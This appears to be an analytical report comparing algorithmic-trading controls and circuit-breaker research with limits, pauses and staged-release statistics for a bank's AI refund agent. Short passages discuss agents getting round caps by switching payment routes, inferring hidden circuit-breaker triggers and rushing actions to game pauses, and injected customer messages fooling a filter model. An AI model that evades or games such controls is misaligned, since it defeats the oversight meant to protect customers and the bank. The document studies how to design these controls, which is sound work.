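Article 16 requires the trader and an independent risk function to monitor trading as it happens, with alerts within five seconds of an event. It also requires the firm to test whether staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. Article 17 requires the firm to compare its own trading records with those of exchanges and other parties. Every year, the firm must also assess itself against the whole regulation and test its systems at twice the highest message and trading volumes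 of the previous six months (Articles 9 and 10). The risk function writes the self-assessment report, internal audit checks it and senior management approves it.

### One order through the checks

Suppose an algorithm must buy 40,000 shares in a company whose last price was €25.00. It divides this "parent order" into 20 "child orders" of 2,000 shares each. The firm already has €17 million of exposure from other trades. The nineteenth child order is priced at €25.10 a share, or €50,200 in total, and must pass these checks before the firm sends it. The limits are invented, and the duplicate check comes from the American rule.

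| Check | The firm's limit | The nineteenth order |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Shares on an approved list | On the list |
| Price collar | Within 3% of the last price (€24.25 to €25.75) | €25.10 |
| Maximum order value | €250,000 | €50,200 |
| Maximum order volume | 10,000 shares | 2,000 shares |
| Duplicate check | One order per reference number | New number |
| Parent total | 40,000 shares | 38,000 including this order |
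| Message limit | 100 a second | 12th message this second |
| Repeated executions | 25, then the algorithm is off | 19th |
| Capital threshold | €20 million | About €17.95 million including this order |

The order passes, and under Article 15 the firm must count it towards the limits as soon as it sends the order, before it knows whether anyone has sold the shares.

Now suppose the algorithm stops recording its purchases, as Knight's router did, and keeps sending orders at the same price. Most of the checks pass every order, because each has a sensible price, a modest size and a new reference number. The check on the parent total blocks the twenty-first order. Without that check, the cap on repeated executions would switch the algorithm off after the twenty-fifth, when the firm had ordered €251,000 of unwanted shares. Without either, the capital threshold would block the sixtieth order, and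 the unwanted orders would total about €1.96 million. At 100 messages a second, this takes well under a second, so an alert that met the legal limit of five seconds could still arrive after all the unwanted orders had been sent.

Checks on single orders therefore do not protect against a fault of this kind, and Everbright's orders got past the Shanghai exchange for the same reason. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) says that limits on child orders alone do not meet the supervisor's expectations. Firms must also limit the parent order and add up the child orders as they go out, partly to catch an algorithm stuck in a loop.

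### The same checks for refunds

Most of these checks carry over to the refund agent, though some do so only in part.

| Trading control | Version for the refund agent | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | A list of the tools and account types the agent may use | Good |
| Price collar | No refund larger than the original charge | Good for payments, none for written promises |
| Maximum order value | $500 a refund | Good |
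| Maximum order volume | A cap on refunds to one customer in a month | Partial, since a fraudster may use many accounts |
| Duplicate check | No earlier refund, paid or pending, for the same purchase | Good |
| Parent total | A cap on all payments arising from one request | Good |
| Message limit | A cap on messages and tool uses per minute | Good |
| Repeated executions | Three attempts at one request, then off until a manager restarts it | Partial, since an agent can try another route |
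| Capital threshold | $15,000 a day during the canary release | Good for payments, none for refusals |
| Kill functionality | Cancel all payments still waiting to go out | Partial, since the agent cannot unsend an email |
| Alerts within five seconds | An alert when refunds per minute jump | Good for volume, poor for wrong decisions |
| Comparison of records | Match the agent's log against the payment system's | Good |

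The duplicate check depends on the rule that orders count when they are sent. If the check counted only confirmed refunds and a confirmation was slow, the agent could assume the first refund had failed and send a second, and the check would let it through. Counting each refund when the agent sends it would block the second payment, but would also delay a retry when the first refund really has failed.

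The cap on repetitions is harder to apply to AI agents. A trading algorithm does recognisably the same thing each time it repeats a strategy, so its repetitions are easy to count. An agent that fails to pay a refund to a card might try a bank transfer, then a credit on next month's bill. The bank should therefore count attempts to fulfil the customer's request rather than uses of any one tool. But it then relies on the agent to link each attempt to the right request, unless software outside the agent attaches a request number to every action.

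There is no good equivalent of a price collar for written promises. A collar works because an order has a price in a known field, and the market supplies another price to compare it with. Suppose the agent writes to a customer, "We will cover any overdraft charges this has caused." The promise contains no amount, and there is no market price or similar benchmark to compare it with. Payment checks don't flag it because no money moves, but the customer may rely on it and the bank may have to honour it.

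The bank could make the agent choose from approved letters, with the amounts filled in from the payment record. This would remove most of the danger, but also much of the reason for using a language model. Alternatively, a clerk could read every message that seems to offer something, but the bank would need a way to identify those messages. A second AI model could flag them, but it would sometimes be wrong, and a customer message that misled the first model might also mislead the second. Such a filter would reduce the number of bad promises but would not limit the amount promised, whereas the $500 cap limits the amount of each refund.

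Wrongful refusals also pass every limit in the table, and RTS 6 offers no model for the sampling of decisions that would find them.

ESMA's advice on blocks is easier to apply to AI agents. Neither the trader nor anyone else on the trading desk must be able to override a hard block, and the trader must not be able to avoid it by splitting a large order into small ones. Changing the block requires a review that involves risk and compliance staff. ESMA recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as retyping the order's details, which would have been a stronger check than Citigroup's pop-up box. The bank could similarly require a clerk who approves a $300 refund to enter the amount and the shop's name from the original record. The parent total would stop the agent from paying $700 as two refunds of $350.

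ESMA also counts trading as algorithmic when a person authorises each order, because the computer still sets the price, quantity or timing. The rules therefore apply. By the same reasoning, the bank should keep its checks on the agent running when a clerk carries out the agent's suggestions.

### The dispute over detailed rules

The American futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), spent most of a decade on a similar rule and then abandoned it. Its December 2015 proposal, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), would have required trading firms, their brokers and the exchanges each to apply specified controls. It would also have required many firms that trade only for themselves to register and hand over their source code on request, without a subpoena. After many objections, the commission reduced the three layers of controls to two in 2016. The criticism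 continued, and in June 2020 the commissioners voted three to two to withdraw the proposal.

The statements attached to the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) give the reasons for the withdrawal. Chairman Heath Tarbert argued that the list of controls dated from 2015 and would not have kept up with changes in the markets. Futures volumes had since risen by more than half. He thought that exchanges understood their own risks better than the regulator did, and he rejected the assumption that automated trading was riskier than other electronic trading, since people also mistype orders. Commissioner Brian Quintenz added that firms and exchanges already had good reason to protect themselves, and that futures industry surveys showed many of the controls were widely used. He thought the demand for source code was probably unconstitutional.

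The commission adopted three principles in December 2020 in place of Regulation AT. The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and to report significant disruptions promptly. The exchanges' rules and controls need only be "reasonably designed" for the purpose. Exchanges and industry groups supported this flexibility. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, considered the principles too imprecise to enforce. It and other critics also said that an exchange's interests differ from the public's. The commission replied that it had already punished breaches of broad principles, as in its 2019 case against the Options Clearing Corporation, which settles options trades.

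The commission approved the principles by four votes to one. Commissioner Dan Berkovitz had opposed withdrawing Regulation AT but supported the principles as a modest step, saying that "something, after a decade, is better than nothing", according to Covington's *CFTC OKs Electronic Trading Rules, Revises Bankruptcy Code* (2020). *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rostin Behnam Regarding Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (Behnam, 2020) questions what the principles added except a box to tick, since the commission had stated that exchanges were already dealing with most if not all of the risks. Behnam had also warned in June that undefined terms would let the regulator decide after an accident what the rule had required. An exchange might therefore find the principles undemanding for years and then face a much stricter reading of them after an accident.

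Behnam's most telling complaint was that the commission withdrew Regulation AT before its staff had a proper chance to study how exchange controls had performed on 20 April 2020. That day the price of an American oil futures contract fell by more than $39 in 20 minutes and ended at −$37.63 a barrel, setting off controls of the type discussed in the proposal. He saw this as arguably the best test available. Neither side could show from the episode that detailed controls worked or that they were unnecessary. Behnam also cited autumn 2019, when message traffic in one interest-rate future rose tenfold and the exchange responded by toughening its penalties. He thought a compulsory message limit could well have prevented this, which is plausible but can't be tested.

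Tarbert's fear of a frozen list looks somewhat exaggerated given Europe's experience. RTS 6 dates from about the same time, and ESMA's 2026 guidance still builds on its list of controls, such as price collars, value limits and message limits. The list has probably lasted because it specifies the kind of check and lets each firm change the number. ESMA did have to add guidance on subjects the regulation does not mention, including AI. A list for agents might become outdated sooner, because their tasks vary widely, from writing letters to editing medical records, and their tools may change within a month.

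Quintenz's argument from self-interest applies to the refund agent's overpayments but not to its wrongful refusals. The bank loses money when the agent pays too much, so it has good reason to install caps even if no rule requires them. When the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the customer bears the loss. Complaints and fines give the bank some reason to prevent these refusals, but a weaker one, so detailed requirements seem more useful for refusals than for payments.

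### What supervisors found

UK and EU supervisors have recently checked what trading firms do in practice. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (August 2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money and found adequate pre-trade controls at all of them. Firms introduced algorithms slowly and in phases, starting with small pilot trades that staff examined closely. Many put established algorithms through the same review as new ones when taking them to a new market. A bank could reasonably do the same when it moves an AI agent from refunds to loan complaints.

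The weaknesses were mostly in the organisation around the controls. Some firms had no formal written procedure for deploying an algorithm, and often no one clearly owned important parts of the process. In some cases the firm had not recorded who was responsible for the pre-trade controls, and some compliance staff had little understanding of how those controls worked. Testing in simulated markets was unsophisticated at some firms, and firms that bought algorithms relied on the seller's tests. Some yearly self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6. According to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA required two of the ten firms to provide attestations, which are formal confirmations of progress.

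These findings about trading firms are encouraging, but the evidence is fairly thin. The FCA relied on the firms' self-assessments and supporting documents, a request for data, and meetings. It does not report testing any firm's controls with faulty orders. "Adequate" therefore means that the controls looked right to experienced supervisors. Citigroup's controls might also have looked right to someone who read about each system separately.

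The crash in Nordic share prices that Citigroup's order set off in 2022 prompted ESMA and the national supervisors to inspect pre-trade controls more widely in 2024. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA concludes CSA on pre-trade controls under MiFID II* (2025) reports that most firms had built the controls into their trading, but that their practices were "often divergent and not always robust". ESMA responded in February 2026 with guidance that is not binding but shows where supervisors think firms fall short. Under the guidance, for example, the head of a trading desk is not independent enough to monitor that desk's traders, and neither is an IT department, which lacks the power to challenge them.

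ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments to a model can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and suggests that firms consider new tests after retraining a model or replacing a supplier. A firm that uses a supplier's algorithm should be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. ESMA also reports that some firms use advanced AI, including generative AI, to produce trading signals on which conventional algorithms then act, often with no person in between. This somewhat qualifies the assurance from FMSB's practitioners that AI in trading works under human supervision. In these firms, pre-trade checks may be the only control between the model's output and the market, and ESMA asks firms to take that into account when they set the limits.

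The guidance also asks firms to count how often each control triggers over a set period, and to use the counts when they review their limits. These counts would help fill the gap left by accident reports, which record controls mainly when they fail. But a price collar that blocked 300 orders in a year may have prevented 300 mistakes, or it may have been too tight and blocked 299 good orders and one bad one. To find out, someone at the firm has to check the blocked orders and record which were wrong.

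## Studies of what trading halts do

A firm's internal limits leave little public evidence unless they fail. Exchanges' circuit breakers are easier to study because trading halts are public and researchers can compare prices before and after them. Researchers still have difficulty establishing whether halts reduce harm, because they cannot observe what the market would have done that day without one.

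### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote a joint report by CFTC and SEC staff that traces the fall to one large sale. At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. Its algorithm was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, so it sold faster when others traded more. In 13 minutes it sold about 35,000 contracts. By then the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

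At 14:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's system paused trading in the contract for five seconds. The exchange had designed this pause to prevent a chain reaction among stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. When few buyers are left, one sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The system paused trading if stop orders would otherwise have moved the price by more than six index points, about half a percent. During the pause traders could enter, change or cancel orders but not trade. An auction like the one that opens each trading day then set a new price.

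Prices steadied when trading resumed and soon began to rise. CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting in the orders that led to the recovery, though it owns the exchange and had an obvious interest in this explanation. Figures from CFTC staff, reported by the futures industry body FIA, partly support CME's explanation. The gap between the best buying and selling prices quickly returned to normal, but there were still far fewer waiting orders than before, so another large sale could still have moved the price a long way.

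Kirilenko and his co-authors had a record of every trade in the contract from 3 to 6 May that identified each account. They used the first three days to pick out the accounts that bought and sold all day without building up large holdings. Such traders normally absorb a sudden sale. They never held more than 6,000 contracts between them during the four days, less than a tenth of what the fund company wanted to sell. The fastest of them traded the same way during the crash as before it. A pause could plausibly help in these conditions by giving other buyers time to arrive, but the study does not test this.

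A single episode can't show that the pause caused the recovery. A breaker trips only after an extreme move, and some extreme moves reverse without a halt, for example because bargain hunters step in. Individual shares offer a rough comparison, since they had no uniform halt across exchanges that day. Many kept falling after the futures had turned. Between 14:40 and 15:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from those at 14:40, yet most of these securities had also recovered by 15:08. The pause may therefore have limited the fall in the futures without being necessary for the recovery. Even this is uncertain, because the futures trade far more heavily than most shares, and their rise probably helped to pull the shares back up.

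Regulators acted before better evidence was available. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that in June 2010 the SEC approved a rule that halted trading in a stock for five minutes on every American exchange if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

### The magnet effect

A breaker can also change prices before it trips. Traders who expect a halt may rush to trade before it, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) used a theoretical model to show that a breaker can increase price movements by making people trade earlier.

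*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) works out the mechanism in more detail. Its model has two groups of investors, one that judges the market's prospects correctly and one that is slightly too pessimistic. The first group borrows to buy extra shares. Without a breaker, the share price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth.

Now suppose trading stops for the rest of the day once the price has fallen 5%. An investor who has borrowed to buy shares cannot sell them during the halt, however bad the news becomes, and could be ruined. The first group must therefore sell the shares it bought with borrowed money before the halt begins. Only the pessimists are left to buy them, so the price at the trigger has to fall to the pessimists' valuation, even if they own only a tenth of the wealth. Because investors can foresee this, the first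 group starts selling as the price approaches the trigger, which makes a halt more likely.

In the paper's main example, the two valuations differ by no more than about 2%, but the effect on volatility (the typical size of price movements) is large. A quarter of the way through the day, daily volatility reaches about 6% at the trigger, whereas without a breaker it peaks at about 3.2%. Three quarters of the way through, it reaches about 4.5%, because a halt would lock investors in for less time. The breaker reduces the number of days on which the gap between the highest and lowest price exceeds 6.5%, but days with a gap of 4.5% to 6.5% become more common.

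An exchange that sets its trigger from price records that predate its breaker will underestimate how often the breaker will trip, because traders were not yet reacting to it. A bank that uses shadow-mode data to set a breaker for its refund agent could make the same mistake if people later learn where the trigger is and change their behaviour.

The model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) leaves out panic and faulty software in order to isolate the costs of a trading halt. A halt therefore has few problems to fix in the model, which cannot settle whether halts are worthwhile. The published version concludes that a circuit breaker can make investors as a whole better or worse off.

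Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* describes how the researchers also tested the model on trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. As the market got closer to its nearest trigger, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, people traded more, and sharp falls became more likely, as the model predicted. It is hard to be sure how much of this the breaker caused, though, because a market gets close to its trigger only by falling a long way, and markets are usually more volatile after a large fall anyway.

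The magnet effect does not seem to depend on inexperienced investors. *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018), a study of daily caps on price changes, cites research on the Tehran stock exchange in which institutional investors played a larger part in the effect than other investors did.

### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker took effect on 4 January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The index hit both triggers on the first day, reaching the second seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it hit both again, and the whole session lasted 30 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that day, its fourth trading day.

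Chen et al. recount that a 1997 trading halt in the United States unfolded similarly. The United States later set its triggers further apart.

| Halt | First trigger | Second trigger | Time from reopening to second trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 27 October 1997 | 4.5% fall, 30 minutes | About 7%, rest of the day | 24 minutes |
| China, 4 January 2016 | 5% fall, 15 minutes | 7%, rest of the day | 7 minutes |
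| United States, March 2020 (four halts) | 7% fall, 15 minutes | 13%, another 15 minutes | Not reached |

The Chinese episode looks like a magnet effect, since after the first halt a further fall of only two percentage points would close the market to anyone who still wanted to sell. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the halts failed to steady the market and delayed price adjustment. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) reports that the pull of individual shares' price ceilings increased six-fold when the index came within 3% of the breaker. That figure comes from a small group of shares and only one of the study's measures.

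In March 2020, the American circuit breaker tripped four times in ten days. Hui Chen told Vereckey that the data showed "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the trigger, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The trading firm Optiver writes in *Market-wide circuit breakers* that exchanges coordinated the halts very well during regular hours, and that many in the industry credit them with maintaining trust. Optiver's praise is somewhat more persuasive because the firm generally wants trading to continue without interruption. The contrast with China is suggestive, but the countries differed in their investors and usual volatility as well as in the gap between triggers.

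On 24 August 2015, the American halts applied to individual securities, and there were more than 1,000 of them. Halting securities one at a time creates a problem for exchange-traded funds. Traders who exploit gaps between a fund's price and the value of the shares it holds, as Everbright's program did, keep the two close together. They cannot do this while trading in the fund or those shares is halted.

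Brugler and Linton (2014), in *Circuit Breakers on the London Stock Exchange*, found that halting a share did not necessarily improve trading in that share, but helped to stop poor trading conditions from spreading to other shares when prices were falling. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993), which studied a small market during the crash of October 1987, reports that halts reduced the initial loss but had no effect in the long run.

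### Designing a pause

The first choice is what should trigger a halt. A large fall in price may reflect bad news, in which case a halt only delays the adjustment. Chen recommends looking for direct evidence of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows mathematically that a trigger based on volatility weakens the magnet effect. The refund bank has a similar choice. Refunds per minute may double because the agent is faulty or because a large shop has collapsed, whereas a rise in duplicate payments is much more direct evidence of a fault.

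The gap between triggers matters if the second has much worse consequences than the first. A bank that pauses its agent at 20 duplicate payments and withdraws it at 22 would leave staff almost no time to investigate.

The right length of a pause depends on who has to act during it. Five seconds is enough for computers to send new orders, but members of an American advisory committee thought it might be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The refund agent's pause needs to last minutes or hours if a clerk has to read several cases to find out what went wrong.

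Restarting needs a procedure too. The Chicago exchange collected orders during its pause and used an auction to find a price before normal trading resumed. A refund agent that receives 20,000 requests a day would have a backlog of about 208 after a 15-minute pause. If it tried to settle them all at once, it would probably trip a breaker set at twice the usual rate, so the bank should release the backlog gradually or give part of it to clerks.

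Finally, a halt in one place can move activity elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model of a main market and a smaller one, traders move to the smaller market when they expect a halt in both, and prices there become more variable. If the bank stops card refunds but leaves bank transfers open, its agent may switch to transfers. A pause should therefore cover every payment method the agent can use.

### Pauses for AI agents

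In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Sarah Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that AI agents could amplify volatility if they respond in similar ways to the same events. She suggested researching whether markets need something like a market-wide circuit breaker or kill switch to limit or stop trading if faulty AI models cause a meltdown. She noted that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work for now.

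In January, members of Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England and the FCA for a "wait-and-see approach" to AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. One practical objection to a market-wide stop is that it would prevent investors with sound models, or none, from reducing their risks. Stopping only AI orders would require exchanges to identify them, which is difficult when an AI model produces a signal and a conventional algorithm sends the order. It could also remove buyers just when the market needs them.

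The Bank is investigating herding through a simulation with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. According to BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), the partners will compare simulated portfolio managers based on language models with rule-based ones. The project's outline also includes exploring the causes of correlated behaviour, its amplification under stress, and possible interventions. A simulation can run the same trading day with and without a circuit breaker, which is impossible in a real market. But its results may not carry over to markets that also contain people. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that language models stayed closer to fundamental values than human traders did and did not reproduce the large bubbles humans produced.

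In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose circuit breakers for markets in which AI agents buy and sell services among themselves. Triggers could include a sudden rise in transactions between agents or one group taking an unusual share of resources. The system might first raise costs or limit the speed of particular agents, and pause all non-essential activity only in more serious cases. Full operation would resume after someone had classified the problem and, if necessary, contained it. The proposal is untested. Gradual limits should give agents less reason to rush than a sudden closure, although an agent that expects higher costs may still hurry to act before they rise.

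A magnet effect could arise among AI agents, because the investors in Chen's model act on calculation rather than panic. Suppose 500 agents each place 10 orders a minute on a platform that pauses everyone at 8,000 orders a minute. After some news, each agent places 14, for a total of 7,000. If every agent then brings forward three more orders to avoid being caught by a pause, the total reaches 8,500 and triggers the pause. Agents built on the same model might be especially likely to do this at the same time. Whether real agents would do it depends on their goals and on what they lose by waiting. A simulation could test this.

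Tomašev and his co-authors would hide details of the monitoring from agents to stop them from gaming it. This should weaken the effect, but agents might infer the trigger after a few pauses, and investors in a public market can reasonably ask to know when it will close.

The refund agent has no rivals, but its customers might rush to claim refunds before it reaches its daily limit. If people learned that it stops paying at $15,000 a day, fraudsters could file claims just after midnight and use up the allowance. The bank should keep the figure private and send any requests made after the limit is reached to clerks, so that honest customers can still get their refunds.

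## How much a small release can show and how much it can lose

If a bank gives its refund agent 200 of the day's 20,000 requests, the 19,800 that clerks still handle serve as a comparison group, which researchers of trading halts lack. But 200 requests a day is a small sample, and a fault that never appears in it can still be expensive at full volume. The bank can use probability theory to work out fairly exactly what such a sample can reveal. The amount it can lose during the small release depends mainly on the limits it sets.

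### What a clean record allows

Suppose the canary runs for 15 days, and clerks re-examine all 3,000 of the agent's decisions and find no mistakes. If the agent errs independently at a rate p, the chance that n decisions are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that leaves at least a 5% chance of such a record is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications.

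For the bank, the upper bound on the error rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At full volume, that is 20 wrong decisions a day, worth about $1,200. The agent may well do better, but the record does not rule out that rate. To lower the bound to one wrong decision a day, the bank needs 60,000 clean decisions, which would take 300 days at the canary's pace or 30 days at 10% of requests.

The 95% means that an agent with an error rate above 0.1% would have had less than a 5% chance of producing this record. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that this agent's error rate is below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on the evidence the bank had about the agent beforehand.

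The rule also needs adjusting once the clerks find a mistake. With one error in 3,000 decisions, the 3 becomes about 4.7 and the upper bound rises to 32 wrong decisions a day. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* criticises the rule for this loss of simplicity and for becoming more pessimistic when several bounds are combined. If the bank found no errors and added up separate bounds for double payments, wrong recipients, wrong amounts and wrongful refusals, it would get 80 errors a day, although the same 3,000 decisions give a bound of only 20 for errors of any kind.

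### Faults too rare to meet

The chance that a particular fault occurs at least once during a canary release is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is now the share of requests that trigger the fault and n is the number of requests the canary handles. The canary handles 5,000 requests over 25 days.

| Share of requests that trigger the fault | Chance that 5,000 requests include one | Frequency at full service |
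|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 20 a day |
| 1 in 10,000 | 39% | 2 a day |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5% | One every 5 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.5% | One every 50 days |

The bank would need about 300,000 requests for a 95% chance of encountering the 1-in-100,000 fault. That would take more than four years of canary traffic or 15 days of full service, so in practice the bank will encounter the fault only after launch. A mistaken $60 refund every five days hardly matters, but the canary would be just as unlikely to reveal a much more harmful fault that occurred equally often.

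An agent may also have many faults that are each rare but together quite common. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, estimate the chance that the next session will bring a kind of failure that testers have not yet seen. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how likely the next animal they record in a forest is to belong to a new species. A classic estimate is the number of species seen exactly once, divided by the total number of animals seen. If many species have turned up only once, there are probably more to find.

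Li and colleagues tried their method on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, whose failures they sorted into 538 kinds. Sampling at random, they needed about 3,000 sessions on average to certify that the chance of a new kind of failure was below 10%. Refunds are a narrower job than programming, so the refund agent should have fewer ways to fail. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that few faults remain once all the known ones are fixed.

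The bank also needs two clerks to re-examine 200 decisions a day at five minutes each. In another experiment, Li and colleagues let an imperfect automatic judge label every session and checked only a random share of its labels. This cut the number of checked labels from about 3,000 to about 900, but the test took nearly 9,000 sessions. The same method would save the bank clerks' time, but at 200 requests a day its canary would last 45 days instead of 15.

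There is little public evidence on how many incidents canary releases prevent. According to Google Cloud's *Canary analysis*, the navigation company Waze estimates that they prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, including most of those that users would notice. The estimate is Waze's own, and faults in its app often show quickly.

### Checking the results every day

Many statistical tests assume that people look at the results once, after a number of cases they chose in advance. A bank might plan to compare the agent with the clerks after 3,000 requests and accept a 5% risk of stopping a good agent by chance. But its managers will check a dashboard every morning, and if they would stop the agent whenever the test came out badly, each check adds to the risk of a false alarm. With ten evenly spaced checks, the risk rises from 5% to about 19%.

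Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015) calculated in *Always Valid Inference* that continuous checking can more than double the false alarms in an experiment with 10,000 observations. Checking forever would make a false alarm certain. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) report in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* that engineers at Netflix repeated tests designed for a single look in order to catch faults early. Their aim was sensible, because waiting for the planned date lets a bad release do more harm. Drug trials have the same problem and leave interim results to independent monitoring boards.

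The same mistake in the other direction is probably more dangerous for a bank. A team that wants to expand its agent can wait for the first morning the figures look good and widen the release then.

### Wald's sequential test

*Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) presents a test that lets you check the results after every case. *An examination of the performance of a natural truncation point* (Lewis, 1992) describes the test for factory inspectors who pass or fail items one at a time, and it works the same way for refunds.

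The bank first chooses two error rates, for example 0.5% as acceptable and 2% as unacceptable. At full volume, these rates mean 100 and 400 wrong decisions a day. It then chooses two risks. Alpha, here 5%, is the chance of stopping an agent whose error rate is acceptable. Beta, here 10%, is the chance of widening the release of an agent whose error rate is unacceptable.

After each decision, the test divides the probability of the record so far if the agent is bad by the probability of the same record if the agent is good. This ratio starts at 1. A wrong decision is four times as likely from the bad agent (0.02/0.005), so each one multiplies the ratio by 4. A correct decision is slightly less likely from the bad agent (0.98/0.995), so each one multiplies the ratio by about 0.985. The bank stops the agent if the ratio reaches (1 − beta)/alpha, which is 18, and widens the release if it falls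 to beta/(1 − alpha), which is about 0.105. Otherwise the canary continues.

Any record that takes the ratio to 18 is at least 18 times as likely to come from the bad agent as from the good one. The bad agent should reach that threshold 90% of the time, so the good agent reaches it about 90%/18, or 5%, of the time. The same reasoning gives the lower threshold, with the two agents swapped. The reasoning holds however often the bank checks the record, because it covers every possible record that reaches a threshold.

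Taking logarithms turns the rule into two parallel lines on a chart of errors against requests. After n requests, the bank stops the agent if there have been at least 2.06 + 0.0108n errors, and widens the release if there have been at most 0.0108n − 1.61.

| Errors so far | Stop the agent | Widen the release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | At request 149 |
| 1 | No | At request 241 |
| 2 | No | At request 333 |
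| 3 | If all came within the first 86 requests | At request 425 |
| 4 | If all came within the first 178 requests | At request 518 |

Three early errors stop the agent because they raise the ratio to 64 (4 × 4 × 4), above the threshold of 18, while two raise it only to 16. On average, the test takes roughly 245 requests if the agent is good and 185 if it is bad, whereas a test that checks the results only once, with similar risks, needs about 400. Agents in between take longest, around 310 requests for an error rate of 1.1%.

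These settings are too lenient for a bank. The agent could qualify for a wider release after 149 clean decisions, in less than a day, but by the rule of three its true error rate could still be 2%. With an acceptable error rate of 0.05% and an unacceptable rate of 0.2%, the agent would need about 1,500 clean decisions, which would take just over a week.

The most common choices are 5% for alpha and 10% for beta, according to *Binomial and Sequential Testing*, by the engineering lecturer Maghsoodloo. In a factory, alpha is the producer's risk of having a good batch rejected, and beta is the consumer's risk of receiving a bad one. A bank that used these values would expose its customers to twice the risk it accepts for its own project. Reducing beta to 1% raises the number of clean decisions needed in the original example from 149 to 300, which seems well worth the extra day.

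Wald's test has no maximum length, because a middling agent's results can stay between the accept and reject lines indefinitely. Lewis simulated a rule that ends the test at a set point and rejects anything still undecided. The risks stayed close to those planned, and in most of the simulated cases the test reached that point less than 15% of the time. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing new versions of AI agents, sends inconclusive results to a person instead. For a payment agent, Lewis's rule is the safer default, because a manager who reviews an inconclusive result is likely to be under pressure to approve it.

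### Comparing the agent with the clerks

Wald's test compares the agent with fixed error rates, so if a wave of fraud makes refunds harder to judge, the agent may cross the stopping line while doing no worse than the clerks. Online experimenters avoid this with always-valid tests, which compare two groups and can be checked at any time. One common version averages Wald's ratio over a range of possible differences between the groups. Johari and colleagues put this version into a commercial platform with thousands of clients. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (Maharaj, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes a related method that Adobe built into its own platform. It shows a range of plausible values for the difference that stays valid however often people check it.

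The choice of measure matters as much as the test. Lindon and colleagues argue that comparing averages misses some of the worst faults, so they compare the whole distribution of values. At Netflix, for example, films can take the same average time to start in a new version while a few viewers wait far longer. Similarly, an agent could match the clerks' average refund of $60 while sending a few large refunds to the wrong people and slightly underpaying many honest customers.

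None of these methods removes the delay before some frauds are discovered, so the test should count a refund as correct only after a clerk has re-examined it.

### How much the bank can lose before a stop

While the canary is gathering this evidence, it can lose money. A simple bound on the loss from a fault is

loss ≤ speed × value × (time to notice + time to halt),

where speed is the number of actions per hour and value is the most that each can cost. A cumulative limit, if the bank has one, caps the result.

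Suppose staff take 30 minutes to notice a fault and another 40 to find the engineer who can cut off the agent's access. At full service and ordinary speed, a loss of $50,000 an hour would total about $58,000 over those 70 minutes. The canary handles 1% of requests, so it would lose about $580. Google also treats the damage as proportional to the share of traffic exposed. In its example, a canary that receives 5% of traffic and fails on a fifth of its requests raises the overall error rate by only one percentage point. The bank must therefore track the canary's errors separately, because they would be hard to see in the overall rate.

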